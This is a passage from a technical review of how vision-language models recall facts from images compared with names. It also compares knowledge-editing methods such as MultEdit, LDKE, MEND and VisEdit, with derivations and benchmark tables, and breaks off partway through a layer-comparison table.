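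Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families answered questions about an entity less accurately from its picture than from its name. The researchers kept a question only if the model could name the pictured entity and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. The models then scored 84.7% with the name and an uninformative image, and 42.05% with the picture alone. The true gap is probably smaller, because the model had already answered every remaining question correctly with the name in view. The researchers also found a gap in sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", where accuracy fell from 98.66% to 31.28%. Adding 17 requires no stored fact about an entity, so the models seem to have trouble in general with using what they recognise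 in a picture for a second step.

### Which layers the models use

To find out where recall happens, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation to causal tracing. For each model they took 100 questions it had answered correctly. They added noise to the embeddings of the entity's name in the language model, or to all the visual tokens in the vision-language model, and measured how far the noise moved the predicted next word. Call this distance L. The score of an MLP or attention layer at one token position is

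score = | G · (H_clean − H_noisy) |

where H is the layer's output in each run and G is the gradient of L with respect to the noisy output. The product estimates how much L would change if the experimenter restored the clean output. One backward pass gives the scores for every layer and position, so there is no need for thousands of separate restorations.

All the text-only models had two important sites, one in the early layers at the entity's name and one in the middle to late layers at the last token. When the entity was shown as a picture, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had an early and a later site, with the early one at the visual tokens. The three LLaVA models tested (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE) had only the later site.

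Attribution patching partly avoids a problem that Basu and colleagues had with noisy pictures, where restoring one visual token left hundreds of others corrupted. It can add up small estimated effects across all the tokens. But the estimate relies on effects growing linearly, which may be wrong when the noise is strong, and taking the absolute value hides whether a layer helps or hurts the answer. The LLaVA models had also answered all of these questions correctly, so they can evidently recall some facts from pictures without the early site. The later layers must therefore be able to supply some facts too.

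Venhoff and colleagues then tested at which layers the identity of the pictured thing becomes available. They used 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, each with a factual question. At every layer, they averaged the internal states over the words of the question and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict the class from the average. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. Because the classes are general categories, the probes don't show when a model can distinguish specific entities, such as the Space Needle and the CN Tower.

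The probes read the question words, but the visual tokens may contain the entity's identity much earlier. Cohen and colleagues tested this by freezing the visual tokens, copying their states from an early layer into every later layer up to layer 20. Even with the tokens frozen from the start, LLaVA-MORE could still name almost half of the entities it normally recognised with a SigLIP encoder (an alternative to CLIP), and over 30% with a CLIP encoder. The connector's output therefore already contained enough information to identify these entities.

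The gap was larger for the entities that LLaVA-MORE could identify early, though it ought to be smaller if late recognition caused it. With the CLIP encoder, the model lost 18.2 points on entities it could identify from the first few layers and 15.4 on the others. With SigLIP, the losses were 18.3 and 17.0. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity, though present, doesn't reach the question words in time.

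This result means the explanation needs refining. In a text-only model, the early MLPs add facts at the name itself, so one would expect the early MLPs in a vision-language model to do the same at the visual tokens, without waiting for the question words. Perhaps the visual tokens carry the entity's identity in a form that these MLPs don't respond to. Venhoff and colleagues found that the connector outputs of the three LLaVA models are almost at right angles to the backbone's word embeddings, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.08. Recall may depend on when the picture produces a state similar to the one the entity's name would produce, which can be later than when a classifier or a later layer could identify the entity.

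### Supplying the missing outputs

If the LLaVA models fail because their early MLPs don't retrieve the fact, supplying the outputs of those MLPs should help. For each of the three models, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that the model had answered wrongly when shown the picture but its original language model had answered correctly when given the name. They saved the language model's early MLP outputs at the name and inserted them into the vision-language model as it processed the picture. The picture has no tokens that correspond to "Space Needle", so they used gradients to estimate which starting position for the insertion would move the answer most towards the language model's.

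This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching the visual tokens corrected 13%. Recovery declined as the researchers widened the range of layers, which they take as further evidence that the early layers matter most.

The 19-point lead over random placement supports the account but probably overstates the effect. The method chose positions using the language model's answer, which was correct in all these cases, while random placement did not use that information. The reported figure also comes from the best-performing range of layers. The method left 65% of the errors uncorrected, and many of these may have other causes.

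The low score for back-patching is weaker evidence, because Biran and colleagues could choose the best layers for each prompt, while Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed block per model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they copied states from layers 6–16, although Cohen and colleagues found that information about the pictured entity's identity is still moving to later positions until about layer 20. In LLaVA-1.5-13B they copied states into layers 13–23 of 40, which leaves out the earliest layers.

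### Naming the entity first

A model can also get the entity into text by writing its name. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with chain-of-thought, prompting the model to describe the image, identify the entity, summarise its knowledge and then answer. Once the model has written "Space Needle", those words go through every layer, starting with the first, as they would in a typed question.

With written reasoning, Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, almost level with its language model's 72%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B closed about half of its gap. But late recognition doesn't explain the gains well. LLaVA-MORE, which recognises entities late, gained five points when given pictures, but its language model also gained five when given names, so the gap stayed at 18 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, which the researchers attribute to less structured replies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, though it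 had almost no gap to close. Written reasoning probably helps for several reasons, and a model has to follow the instructions well enough to benefit.

### Reconciling this with early layers that looked causal

Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves facts about pictured entities in layers 1 to 4, at words such as "this building". Venhoff and colleagues found no important early site in LLaVA, although they too included the question words in their scores. But Basu and colleagues changed only the words and measured how restoring a layer affects the probability of the answer, whereas Venhoff and colleagues damaged only the picture and estimated the effect on the whole predicted distribution.

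Both sets of measurements could be right if the early effect in the word-swapping experiment came mainly from restoring the instruction to look at the picture. Damaging the picture leaves that instruction intact, so there is nothing to restore in the early layers. If so, the early MLPs matter for answering the question but don't store which city the Space Needle is in. They might also add general information about buildings, which would be the same for every tower.

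Alternatively, LLaVA may retrieve a little about the pictured entity early, and the gradient estimate may be too crude to detect it. The first reading fits better with the weak probe results in the early layers and with Cohen and colleagues' finding that replacing the visual tokens at layer 14 still changed the named entity every time.

Swapping only the photo could show what the early MLP layers do in LLaVA. The test would copy the outputs of layers 1 to 4 at "this building" from a run with a photo of the CN Tower into a run with the Space Needle. If the answer moves towards "Toronto", those layers retrieve the city. If the answer changes only when the copied outputs come from the middle layers, the early layers just direct the model to the picture.

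### Later evidence on other model families

Venhoff and colleagues examined the internals of only five models, chosen for their very large or very small gaps. They suggest that Gemma-3-12B recognises entities early because it trained on images and text from the start, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B because its multimodal training covered over four trillion tokens. These explanations are plausible but untested. A model's general design is a poor guide to when it recognises entities, since Qwen2.5-VL joins its parts with a connector, just as LLaVA does.

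In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", and then asked about the entity by name or by picture. When they switched off five MLP layers at a time at the visual tokens, the early layers had the largest effect on whether Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the stored answer. This agrees with separate evidence from Venhoff and colleagues that Gemma and Qwen use early MLPs for pictures. In Ministral-3-8B, the effect was concentrated in layers 9 to 14.

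Even in these models, recognising an entity seems to take longer from a picture than from a name. The models followed the false statement more often when the question named the entity than when it showed a picture. Paraselli and colleagues explain that a name can connect with the statement early enough to suppress recall, while a picture connects with it too late. Copying the visual tokens' late states into the first layer lowered the rate of stored answers to near the rate for names. Recognition that is early enough to retrieve a fact may therefore still be too late for other purposes. Chain-of-thought prompting left a gap between pictures and names in all three of the models they examined closely.

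A model can also show no average gap and still fail on particular facts. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) looked for questions where a model recognised the entity in the picture but answered correctly only when the question named it. These made up 14.4% to 21.0% of the PopVQA questions across four models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Venhoff and colleagues compared averages, in which questions that go better with a picture can cancel out questions that go worse. Vo and colleagues also used an easier recognition test, in which the model only had to answer yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones.

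Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) propose a reason for the delay in *Process then Retrieve*. In the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B, they found that visual tokens already carry organised meaning when they enter the backbone and change little afterwards, while text tokens build up their meaning layer by layer. The early layers may therefore concentrate on the text. Replacing the visual tokens' states in layers 15–17 with their states from layers 2–4 barely changed the output. But that would also happen if the model had already taken what it needed from the picture by layer 15. The prompt also asked for a count of objects, which involves no stored facts.

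Li and colleagues found that newer models still differ between families. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 resolve conflicts between a picture and stored knowledge at different depths, so an editor can't reuse one family's layer number for another.

### What this implies for an edit

Suppose a model has stored Portland as the Space Needle's city, and an editor corrects the error with a method like ROME, using the tower's name. Let k be the key that the name produces at the edited MLP, scaled to length one, and let d be the change in output that the editor wants. As in the earlier example with the encoder, the smallest edit changes the output for any other state k′ by d(k · k′).

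A reworded typed question still contains the name, so k′ is close to k and the edit has almost its full effect. When a LLaVA-type model is given a photo, probably no position produces a key like k at such an early layer, so the edit does little. A state similar to the name's may form later, but it then passes through MLPs that the editor hasn't changed. If one of those also supplies the city, the model will answer "Seattle" to the typed question and "Portland" to the photo. The same edit is more likely to work for both in a model like Gemma-3-12B, where the picture leads to recall in the early layers.

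This is an inference from how the models recall facts. No published experiment appears to have tested it directly by rewriting a fact under an entity's name in early layers and then asking about a picture the model recognises. The closest results are for other tasks. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of successful text edits show up in the images a model generates, and that making the model state the edited fact in words first helps. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* that edits made with a picture and a name together often fail on text-only questions, which they trace to separate groups of neurons.

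*Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that changing the name a model gives need not change the facts it recalls. After editing with MEND, LLaVA gave the new name for a picture 99.0% of the time. But on follow-up questions about the picture, such as which university the person attended, it still gave the old entity's facts 92.1% of the time, compared with 92.2% before the edit.

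In-context editing may have a similar weakness, because it relies on the model connecting a statement in the prompt with the entity in the question. Paraselli and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B prompts that stated the wrong country for a building. The model still gave its stored answer 2% of the time when the question named the building and 83% of the time when the question showed a photo of it. The larger Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap.

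The inference also raises a doubt about early edits that do work with pictures. MultEdit, Basu and colleagues' editor, takes its key from the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building", so the key is present when the user asks about a photo. But if, in the first few layers, those words carry little information about which building is pictured, the key will be almost the same for the CN Tower. The edit should then make the model say that the CN Tower is in Seattle too. Basu and colleagues checked for side effects on unrelated questions, but that check would probably miss this error.

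A direct test would start with entities that each model can name from a photo. It would edit one fact about each entity using its name, first in an early layer and then in a later one, and keep only edits that succeed on typed questions. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, the early edits should carry over to photos more often in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in the LLaVA models. Asking the model to write the entity's name before answering should narrow this difference, at least in models that reliably follow that instruction.

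## Editing weights in the language backbone

An edit to the language backbone can make the new answer depend on both the picture and the question, which an edit to the vision encoder or to most connectors can't do. Whether it does depends on which internal state triggers the edit. This is easy to see in MultEdit, the editor Basu and colleagues based on their tracing results, because it changes a single matrix by a short formula.

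### How MultEdit calculates the change

Each MLP layer ends with a projection matrix W. Like ROME, MultEdit treats this matrix as a store of keys (its inputs) and values (its outputs). Correcting the city for the Space Needle takes three steps.

1. It runs the model on the photo and the question "Which city is this building in?", and records the key k at the last word of the phrase that refers to the image, which is "building".
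2. It treats the matrix's output at that word as a free vector z and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model gives "Seattle" a high probability. The weights stay fixed during this step. The result is the new value, z*.
3. It solves for a new matrix W that turns k into something close to z* while staying close to the old matrix W′.

The third step minimises

‖Wk − z*‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

The first term is the error on the edited key, and the second is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, multiplied by a constant λ. At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero, so

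(Wk − z*)kᵀ + λ(W − W′) = 0

Let Δ = W − W′ be the change, and let r = z* − W′k be the gap between the new value and the old output. The equation then becomes

Δ(λI + kkᵀ) = r kᵀ

A matrix of the form Δ = c·r kᵀ solves this, because kᵀ(λI + kkᵀ) = (λ + kᵀk)kᵀ. Comparing the two sides gives c = 1/(λ + kᵀk), and therefore

W = W′ + (z* − W′k)kᵀ / (λ + kᵀk)

Basu and colleagues give an equivalent version with a matrix inverse. The weight change has rank one, as in ROME, and can be computed on a CPU. For any other key k′, the output changes by r(kᵀk′)/(λ + kᵀk).

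A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. The first number in each key represents the words "this building", and the second represents the building in the photo. Suppose the words dominate in an early layer, so that the Space Needle gives k = (1, 0.1) and the CN Tower gives k′ = (1, −0.1). Let W′ be the identity matrix, which returns each key unchanged, let z* be (0, 1.1), and let λ be 0.01, the value MultEdit uses. Then r = (−1, 1) and λ + kᵀk = 1.02, so the rows of the change are (−0.98, −0.098) and (0.98, 0.098).

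The output for the Space Needle moves from (1, 0.1) to about (0.01, 1.09), 99% of the way to the target. The output for the CN Tower moves from (1, −0.1) to about (0.03, 0.87), a shift 97% as large as the one intended for the Space Needle. The edited model would probably place both towers in Seattle. If the picture contributed as much to the keys as the words, the keys might be (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is zero, so the same kind of edit would not change the output for the CN Tower.

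The penalty λ does not help here, because it shrinks the shift by the same proportion for every key. ROME partly protects against this by using key statistics from a large body of text to steer the change away from directions that many keys share.

### What the tests of MultEdit measured

Basu and colleagues first tried MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people, brands and companies. The edits raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when a language model had reworded the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions about images fell by 1.5 percentage points.

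The second test used rare landmarks from Encyclopedic VQA, a dataset of detailed questions that vision-language models answer poorly. A typical question is which country an island or a house is in. After the edit, the probability of the right answer was 0.83, or 0.79 when the question was reworded, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4 points. In both tests MultEdit did better than fine-tuning, with or without a limit on how much the weights could change.

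These figures are average probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the reliability percentages from other papers. The tests also didn't include new photos of the same landmark or typed questions that name it, so it's unclear whether MultEdit taught the model a fact about the landmark or only a new response to one photo and question.

### Does "this building" pick out one building?

MultEdit worked best at layer 2. By that layer, attention has already passed some image information to the word "building", but LLaVA seems to recognise entities in later layers, so this information may not be enough to tell one tower from another.

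The only way to detect a key that ignores the picture is to ask the same question about a different building. Reworded questions don't test for this because the photo stays the same, and such a key would also pass a test with a new photo of the Space Needle.

The locality test of Basu and colleagues probably did not do this often. It drew on their film questions, which all refer to "this director", and on OK-VQA, whose questions range from pastries to airline logos. If 2% of the test questions contained the words "this building" and the edit made the model answer all of them wrongly, accuracy would fall by at most two points, so a loss of 1.5 points is compatible with complete failure on other buildings. Two of the four landmark examples they print ask "In which country is this house located?" about different photos, so a better test would have been to correct one and then ask about the other.

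*Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ScopeEdit, a newer editor designed for long series of corrections. It changes the last seven language layers and the visual projection layer. After 100 edits to BLIP-2, multimodal locality was 96.8% on MMEdit's unrelated questions but only 10.5% on VLKEB, where the test pictures resemble the edited one. For LLaVA-1.5 the figures were 91.4% and 51.2%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but gaps this large suggest that an editor can score well on unrelated questions and still change many answers about similar pictures.

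Text-only questions are an even weaker check of whether an edit has changed unrelated answers. In *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026), the memory-based editor WISE preserved 100% of BLIP-2's answers to unrelated text questions but only 9% of its answers to unrelated questions about images.

### Choosing layers for each edit

MultEdit uses the same layer for every edit. LDKE, the method in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, chooses layers separately for each edit and adds a switch to limit where the edit applies.

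To choose the layers, LDKE runs the unedited model once on the photo and question. At the last token of the prompt, it takes the internal state just before and just after each MLP and converts both into word probabilities with the model's own output matrix. The score of layer ℓ is the change in the log-probability of the desired answer:

c_ℓ = log P_after("Seattle") − log P_before("Seattle")

LDKE then edits the highest-scoring layers in the second half of the network. Calculating the scores takes about 5 milliseconds in BLIP-2, whereas causal tracing takes six to ten minutes per example, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

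Oddly, the score measures which layers already raise the probability of the new answer, though the purpose of the edit is to override the old one. It also depends on relative change, so a layer that raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.004 scores 1.39, while one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.30 scores 0.41. A high score might therefore come from a layer that makes every city name a little more likely. The restriction to later layers is based on the tracing of everyday objects by Li, Ye and colleagues, and it excludes MultEdit's layer 2 from the start.

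A hypernetwork adapted from MEND produces the weight changes for the chosen layers. Before a new question reaches the first edited layer, the switch uses a small trained classifier to compare the question's last-token state with that of the original edit. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.5, the model uses the edited weights. Otherwise, it uses the old ones.

Training matters because the untrained states barely distinguish related questions from unrelated ones. In BLIP-2, the average similarity to the edit was 0.75 for related questions about the same picture and 0.68 for unrelated ones. After training, the averages were 0.70 and 0.30, so the threshold falls between them.

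The table compares LDKE with plain fine-tuning of late language layers and with MEND. The first three rows come from FGVEdit, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues which tests models with further questions about the edited picture, and the last two come from VLKEB. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Gemma 3: fine-tuning | Gemma 3: MEND | Gemma 3: LDKE | InternVL3.5: fine-tuning | InternVL3.5: MEND | InternVL3.5: LDKE |
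|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 100.0 | 88.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| Related questions, same picture | 28.0 | 47.0 | 53.2 | 26.0 | 70.9 | 73.3 |
| Unrelated questions, same picture | 23.4 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 17.6 | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Multimodal locality | 33.0 | 90.4 | 99.1 | 18.3 | 92.2 | 99.8 |
| Portability | 21.3 | 37.7 | 45.2 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 18.6 |

LDKE leads on every measure except reliability, where fine-tuning has a perfect score. Its margin over MEND is small for questions about the edited picture and larger for multimodal locality and portability.

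In the locality rows for InternVL3.5, LDKE preserved 99.8% of the answers about other pictures but only 23.5% of the answers to unrelated questions about the edited picture. When the switch is off, the original weights run and the answer can't change, so the switch must have been wrongly on for at least three quarters of those unrelated questions. A classifier that separates pictures well may still fail to separate questions about one picture. The switch worked much better in BLIP-2, where LDKE preserved 86.2% of the answers to unrelated questions about the edited picture.

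LDKE's reliability also fell to near zero after ten edits in a row. The researchers explain that the hypernetwork learned to edit the original weights, so its changes stop working as successive edits alter those weights.

The same experiments include a rare direct comparison between the vision encoder and the backbone, in Gemma 3. The FT(Vis) baseline changes one late layer of the vision encoder in that model, whereas it changes the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and the projector in InternVL3.5. On FGVEdit, the encoder edit was 18% reliable, against 100% for an edit to a language layer. On VLKEB, the encoder edit was 90.3% reliable, but the model gave the new answer for only 34.8% of new pictures of the same entity. The language edit scored 100% on both measures. The encoder edit used 15 training steps and the language edit used one, at the same learning rate. In these experiments, a single answer in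 Gemma 3 was much easier to fix in the backbone, though a better-tuned encoder edit might close some of the gap.

### Does tracing predict the best layer to edit?

MultEdit and LDKE both rest on the assumption that an editor should change the layers where the model handles the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this in GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The researchers took 652 facts that the model completed correctly and traced each one. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time, choosing nine layers spread through the network. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

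rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Here P is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing is a good guide, edits at a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, ROME's usual site in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

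The scores varied little, which is one reason for caution. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the drop there. But the researchers found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets.

They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer after noise had damaged the subject's name. In this task, tracing did predict editing success to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer for each fact.

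A likely explanation is that an edit can add a new value that outweighs what the other layers contribute, without having to replace the stored fact, and that many layers have room for such a value.

There is less evidence from vision-language models. Basu and colleagues found that MultEdit raised the probability of the right answer more in early layers than in middle or late ones, as their tracing would suggest, though the later edits also raised it considerably. But they placed every edit at the last word of the phrase that refers to the image, such as "building". A new value there affects the answer only if later attention layers carry it to the end of the question. Much of this transfer seems to happen in layers 16 and 17, so an edit at that word in a later layer is at a disadvantage whatever the layer stores. A fairer comparison would place the later edits at the last token.

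The comparison in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* is kinder to tracing. Editing the last three layers gave 70.9% on related questions about the same picture. Layers chosen by causal tracing gave 75.0%, and LDKE's quick score gave 76.3%. Reliability differed by little more than a point. (The caption says Gemma 3, but the first row repeats MEND's results for InternVL3.5, so that was probably the model.)

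Choosing layers by either method therefore beat editing the last three layers by four or five points. The gain might come only from avoiding the end of the network. A comparison with editing a fixed set of middle layers, or layers picked at random from the second half, would show whether choosing layers for each fact helps.

In the pilot study for ScopeEdit, Li and colleagues edited LLaVA-1.5 and measured how strongly each layer then responded at the visual tokens and the answer tokens. The deeper language layers responded most strongly, and the same pattern appeared in BLIP-2, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. This doesn't contradict MultEdit's success at layer 2, because the response after an edit depends partly on where the editor wrote the change and isn't evidence of where the model recalled the fact beforehand.

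The pilot study also gives a reason not to rank layers by reliability alone. Among edits that succeeded on the original question, 28.6% failed to carry over to rewordings or new versions of the picture, 7.2% spread to unrelated inputs, and 2.0% did both.

### Edited models that ignore the picture

*Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* gives an example in which an editor corrects a model to say that the shoes of a boy in a photo are black. The edited model then also says "black" when shown yellow shoes, and when asked the question with no picture. The researchers call this transient blindness, meaning that the model responds to wording that resembles the edit and neglects the image. MultEdit's locality test could have missed this failure, though the researchers did not test MultEdit.

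Their evaluation, De-VQA, recombines questions and pictures. For each edit, it finds a similar question with a different correct answer and an unrelated question, each with its own picture. It then pairs the edited question with the other pictures or with none, and the edited picture with the other questions. Under their published rule, a model passes these tests if it gives any answer except the edited one. Even a nonsensical reply would pass, so the scores measure how far the edit spreads, not whether the model still answers well.

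The table gives pass rates in percent for edits to visual questions from MMEdit, so higher is better. The last row is MMEdit's usual multimodal locality measure. "Backbone" means MEND applied to MLP weights in the last three language layers, and "remedy" means the same editor with the researchers' extra training. "Q-Former" means MEND applied to three layers of the connector, which the paper calls the visual encoder. Where the paper's tables disagree, the table below uses the figure that appears most often.

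| Test | BLIP-2: backbone | BLIP-2: remedy | BLIP-2: Q-Former | MiniGPT-4: backbone | MiniGPT-4: remedy | MiniGPT-4: Q-Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question, similar picture | 6.0 | 25.0 | 54.0 | 1.0 | 52.0 | 56.5 |
| Edited question, unrelated picture | 7.0 | 48.5 | 68.5 | 3.0 | 62.0 | 94.5 |
| Edited question, no picture | 4.0 | 37.5 | 100 | 8.5 | 76.0 | 98.0 |
| Similar question, edited picture | 1.5 | 36.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 64.5 | 1.5 |
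| Unrelated question, edited picture | 68.5 | 69.5 | 12.2 | 84.0 | 68.4 | 20.1 |
| Unrelated question, its own picture | 95.6 | 80.5 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 69.0 | 66.0 |

MEND's edits to the backbone tied the new answer mainly to the question. When the edited question came with an unrelated picture, the models gave the edited answer 93% and 97% of the time. MEND still looks safe by the usual measure, with 95.6% and 88.7% in the last row, because that measure does not detect this problem.

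Edits to the Q-Former spread less to other pictures than edits to the language backbone, but they did far more damage to unrelated questions about the edited picture, as expected from a connector that doesn't read the question. They spread less partly because they were over 20% less reliable, and an edit that fails can't spread. Edits at both sites also changed answers to similar questions about the edited picture.

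To explain the blindness, the researchers compared how much MEND changed the model's representations at image tokens and at text tokens. On inputs that resembled the edit, the change at image tokens was about 2% as large as at text tokens. They also traced which tokens most influenced the output and found that image tokens contributed less in the edited layers after the edit.

These measurements describe the imbalance but don't fully explain it. In the last three layers, the final token already contains most of the image information it will receive, so changes at the image tokens could have little effect on the answer anyway. A simpler explanation applies to MultEdit's key. If the wording dominates the state that triggers the edit, any image shown with that wording will also trigger it.

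The proposed remedy adds a penalty to MEND's training. The full loss is

0.1 × (edit loss) + (usual locality loss) + (new locality loss)

The new term penalises changes the edit makes to the model's output on three kinds of input: the edited question with an unrelated picture, the edited question with no picture, and a similar question with its own picture. Reliability stayed above 98% in both models, and pass rates rose sharply on all four tests in the first four rows, including two that use kinds of input not used in training. In a Qwen model, the score for mismatched pictures and questions rose from 19.5% to 50.5%, but the average of reliability and generality fell from 94.7% to 90.8%.

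The training examples have to include questions similar to the edited one. Without them, BLIP-2 scored 98% on the edited question with an unrelated picture but only 3% on a similar question about the edited picture.

The remedy lowered ordinary locality by 15 points in BLIP-2 and 20 in MiniGPT-4. With the remedy, BLIP-2 still gave the edited answer three times out of four when asked the edited question about a similar picture. This is the kind of error that would spread a correction for the Space Needle to the CN Tower.

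## Editing image representations inside the language backbone

When MEND edits the backbone's weights, it often ties the new answer to the wording of the question rather than to the picture. As the language backbone processes a picture, each layer updates the vectors at the visual-token positions. VisEdit and DualEdit change these vectors partway through the backbone without changing the model's weights, so later layers receive an altered representation of the picture. The "visual layer 19" that Shi and colleagues edit with DualEdit is therefore a layer of the language backbone, not of the vision encoder.

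### Where the image influences the answer

Chen and colleagues presented VisEdit at AAAI 2025. They decided where to intervene by measuring, in two ways, how LLaVA-1.5 turns image information into an answer.

The first measure looks at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its next word. Each attention and MLP module adds its output to the state at that token:

final state = starting state + Σ (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers

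Multiplying both sides by the matrix that converts states into word scores splits the score for "Seattle" into one part per module. (Real models normalise the final state first, so the split is approximate.) For a module output r, Chen and colleagues calculate

contribution(r) = √(p(r) × v(r))

Here p(r) is the probability of the answer word if r alone determined the output, and v(r) is r's score for that word divided by the largest absolute score for it from any module. The contribution combines both because an output can favour "Seattle" over every other word and still be too weak to matter. If p is 0.04 and v is 0.25, the contribution is 0.1.

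On MMEdit's visual questions, deep layers contributed more than shallow ones in LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. When the researchers repeated the calculation with wrong answer words as a check, the contributions fell about tenfold and no longer rose steadily with depth, though they were still slightly higher in the last few layers.

The second measure shows which parts of the picture a layer draws on. The researchers add strong noise to the state of one visual token, keep the others fixed, and compare the next attention module's output at the last token before (a) and after (ã):

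influence = ½ (1 − cos(a, ã))

The result is 0 if the output keeps its direction and 1 if it reverses. In LLaVA-1.5, the influential areas had no obvious meaning in layers 0 to 10. They were sometimes more focused but still noisy in layers 10 to 18, and matched what the prompt asked about in layers 19 to 30. For the prompt "The tool in the picture that can be used to serve soup is a", the influential areas in the deep layers were concentrated on a specific object that the prompt didn't name.

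Chen and colleagues infer that early layers collect the meaning of the question at the last token, and that deeper layers then use it to extract the relevant information from the image. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that swapping LLaVA's visual tokens as late as layer 14 changes which entity it names. But the heatmaps show only a few examples and measure the effect on one attention module instead of on the answer.

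### The adapter and the influence mapper

VisEdit adds a small trained network, the adapter, at one layer of the backbone. For the Space Needle, an edit would work like this.

1. The model reads the photo, the question and the new answer "Seattle" in a single pass. VisEdit saves the states of all these tokens at the chosen layer as a matrix E.
2. When the model later receives any picture, each visual token h at that layer takes a weighted mixture of the saved states through cross-attention:

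   Δ = softmax(h W₁ (E W₂)ᵀ) E W₃

3. A second component, the influence mapper, compares h with the saved state e at the last token of the edited question. It gives each visual token a strength between 0 and 1:

   c = sigmoid(f₁(h) · f₂(e))

4. The visual token becomes h + cΔ, and the remaining layers run as usual.

Chen and colleagues train only the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ and the two small networks f₁ and f₂. The adapter has 21 million parameters for BLIP-2 and 33 million for LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4, and training takes about two days on two graphics cards. After that, an edit requires only one forward pass, but the adapter and the saved states have to stay attached to the model.

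The training loss rewards the new answer on the edited case, a reworded question and a new image, and penalises changes to unrelated outputs. Three further terms train the mapper to raise the strengths for images within the edit's scope, lower them for unrelated images, and shift them towards the regions that the influence measure identifies.

In one example, the researchers edited LLaVA-1.5 to describe a skateboarder as playing football. The model still used the same part of the photo after the edit, so the adapter seems to have changed the information the model gets from that region rather than which region it uses. In another example, after an edit on a picture of bananas, the mapper also selected the bananas in a new picture, even though they were peeled in only one of the pictures.

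Like edits to the vision encoder and most connectors, VisEdit alters an image in the same way for every question about it. The visual tokens come before the question, so their states don't depend on it, and the mapper uses the question from the original edit, not the current one. Suppose a photo has one visual token for the tower, (1, 0), and one for the sky, (0, 1), and the adapter proposes adding (0, 2) to each. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.05, the tokens become (1, 1.8) and (0, 1.1). The model can answer a question about the colour of the sky mostly from the sky token, which has barely changed, but for a question about the tower's height it has to use the heavily altered tower token. MMEdit doesn't include a second question about the edited picture, so the published scores don't measure how often this causes an error.

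The explanation that VisEdit limits an edit to a region of the picture also fits LLaVA better than BLIP-2, whose 32 visual tokens don't correspond to fixed patches. All the published pictures of the mapper's output come from LLaVA-1.5. But VisEdit scored slightly better on BLIP-2, so its success can't depend on selecting a visible region.

### How the choice of layer affects VisEdit

On MMEdit's visual questions, VisEdit's reliability was 98.83% in BLIP-2 and 95.99% in LLaVA-1.5, compared with 92.60% and 92.30% for MEND. VisEdit's multimodal locality was 92.30% and 94.12%, compared with 65.15% and 81.13% for MEND. The fine-tuning baselines, FT-V and FT-L, are a poor standard of comparison because their reliability in BLIP-2 was only about four points above the 20.57% that a later paper with the same lead author reports for the unedited model.

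Chen and colleagues then placed the adapter at seven different depths in BLIP-2, whose language backbone has 32 layers. The last column averages all five standard measures, including text locality, which is 100% in every row because a text-only question has no visual tokens to change.

| Layer | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Multimodal locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
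| 0 | 95.10 | 93.70 | 94.43 | 84.51 | 93.55 |
| 5 | 95.16 | 94.63 | 94.49 | 86.51 | 94.16 |
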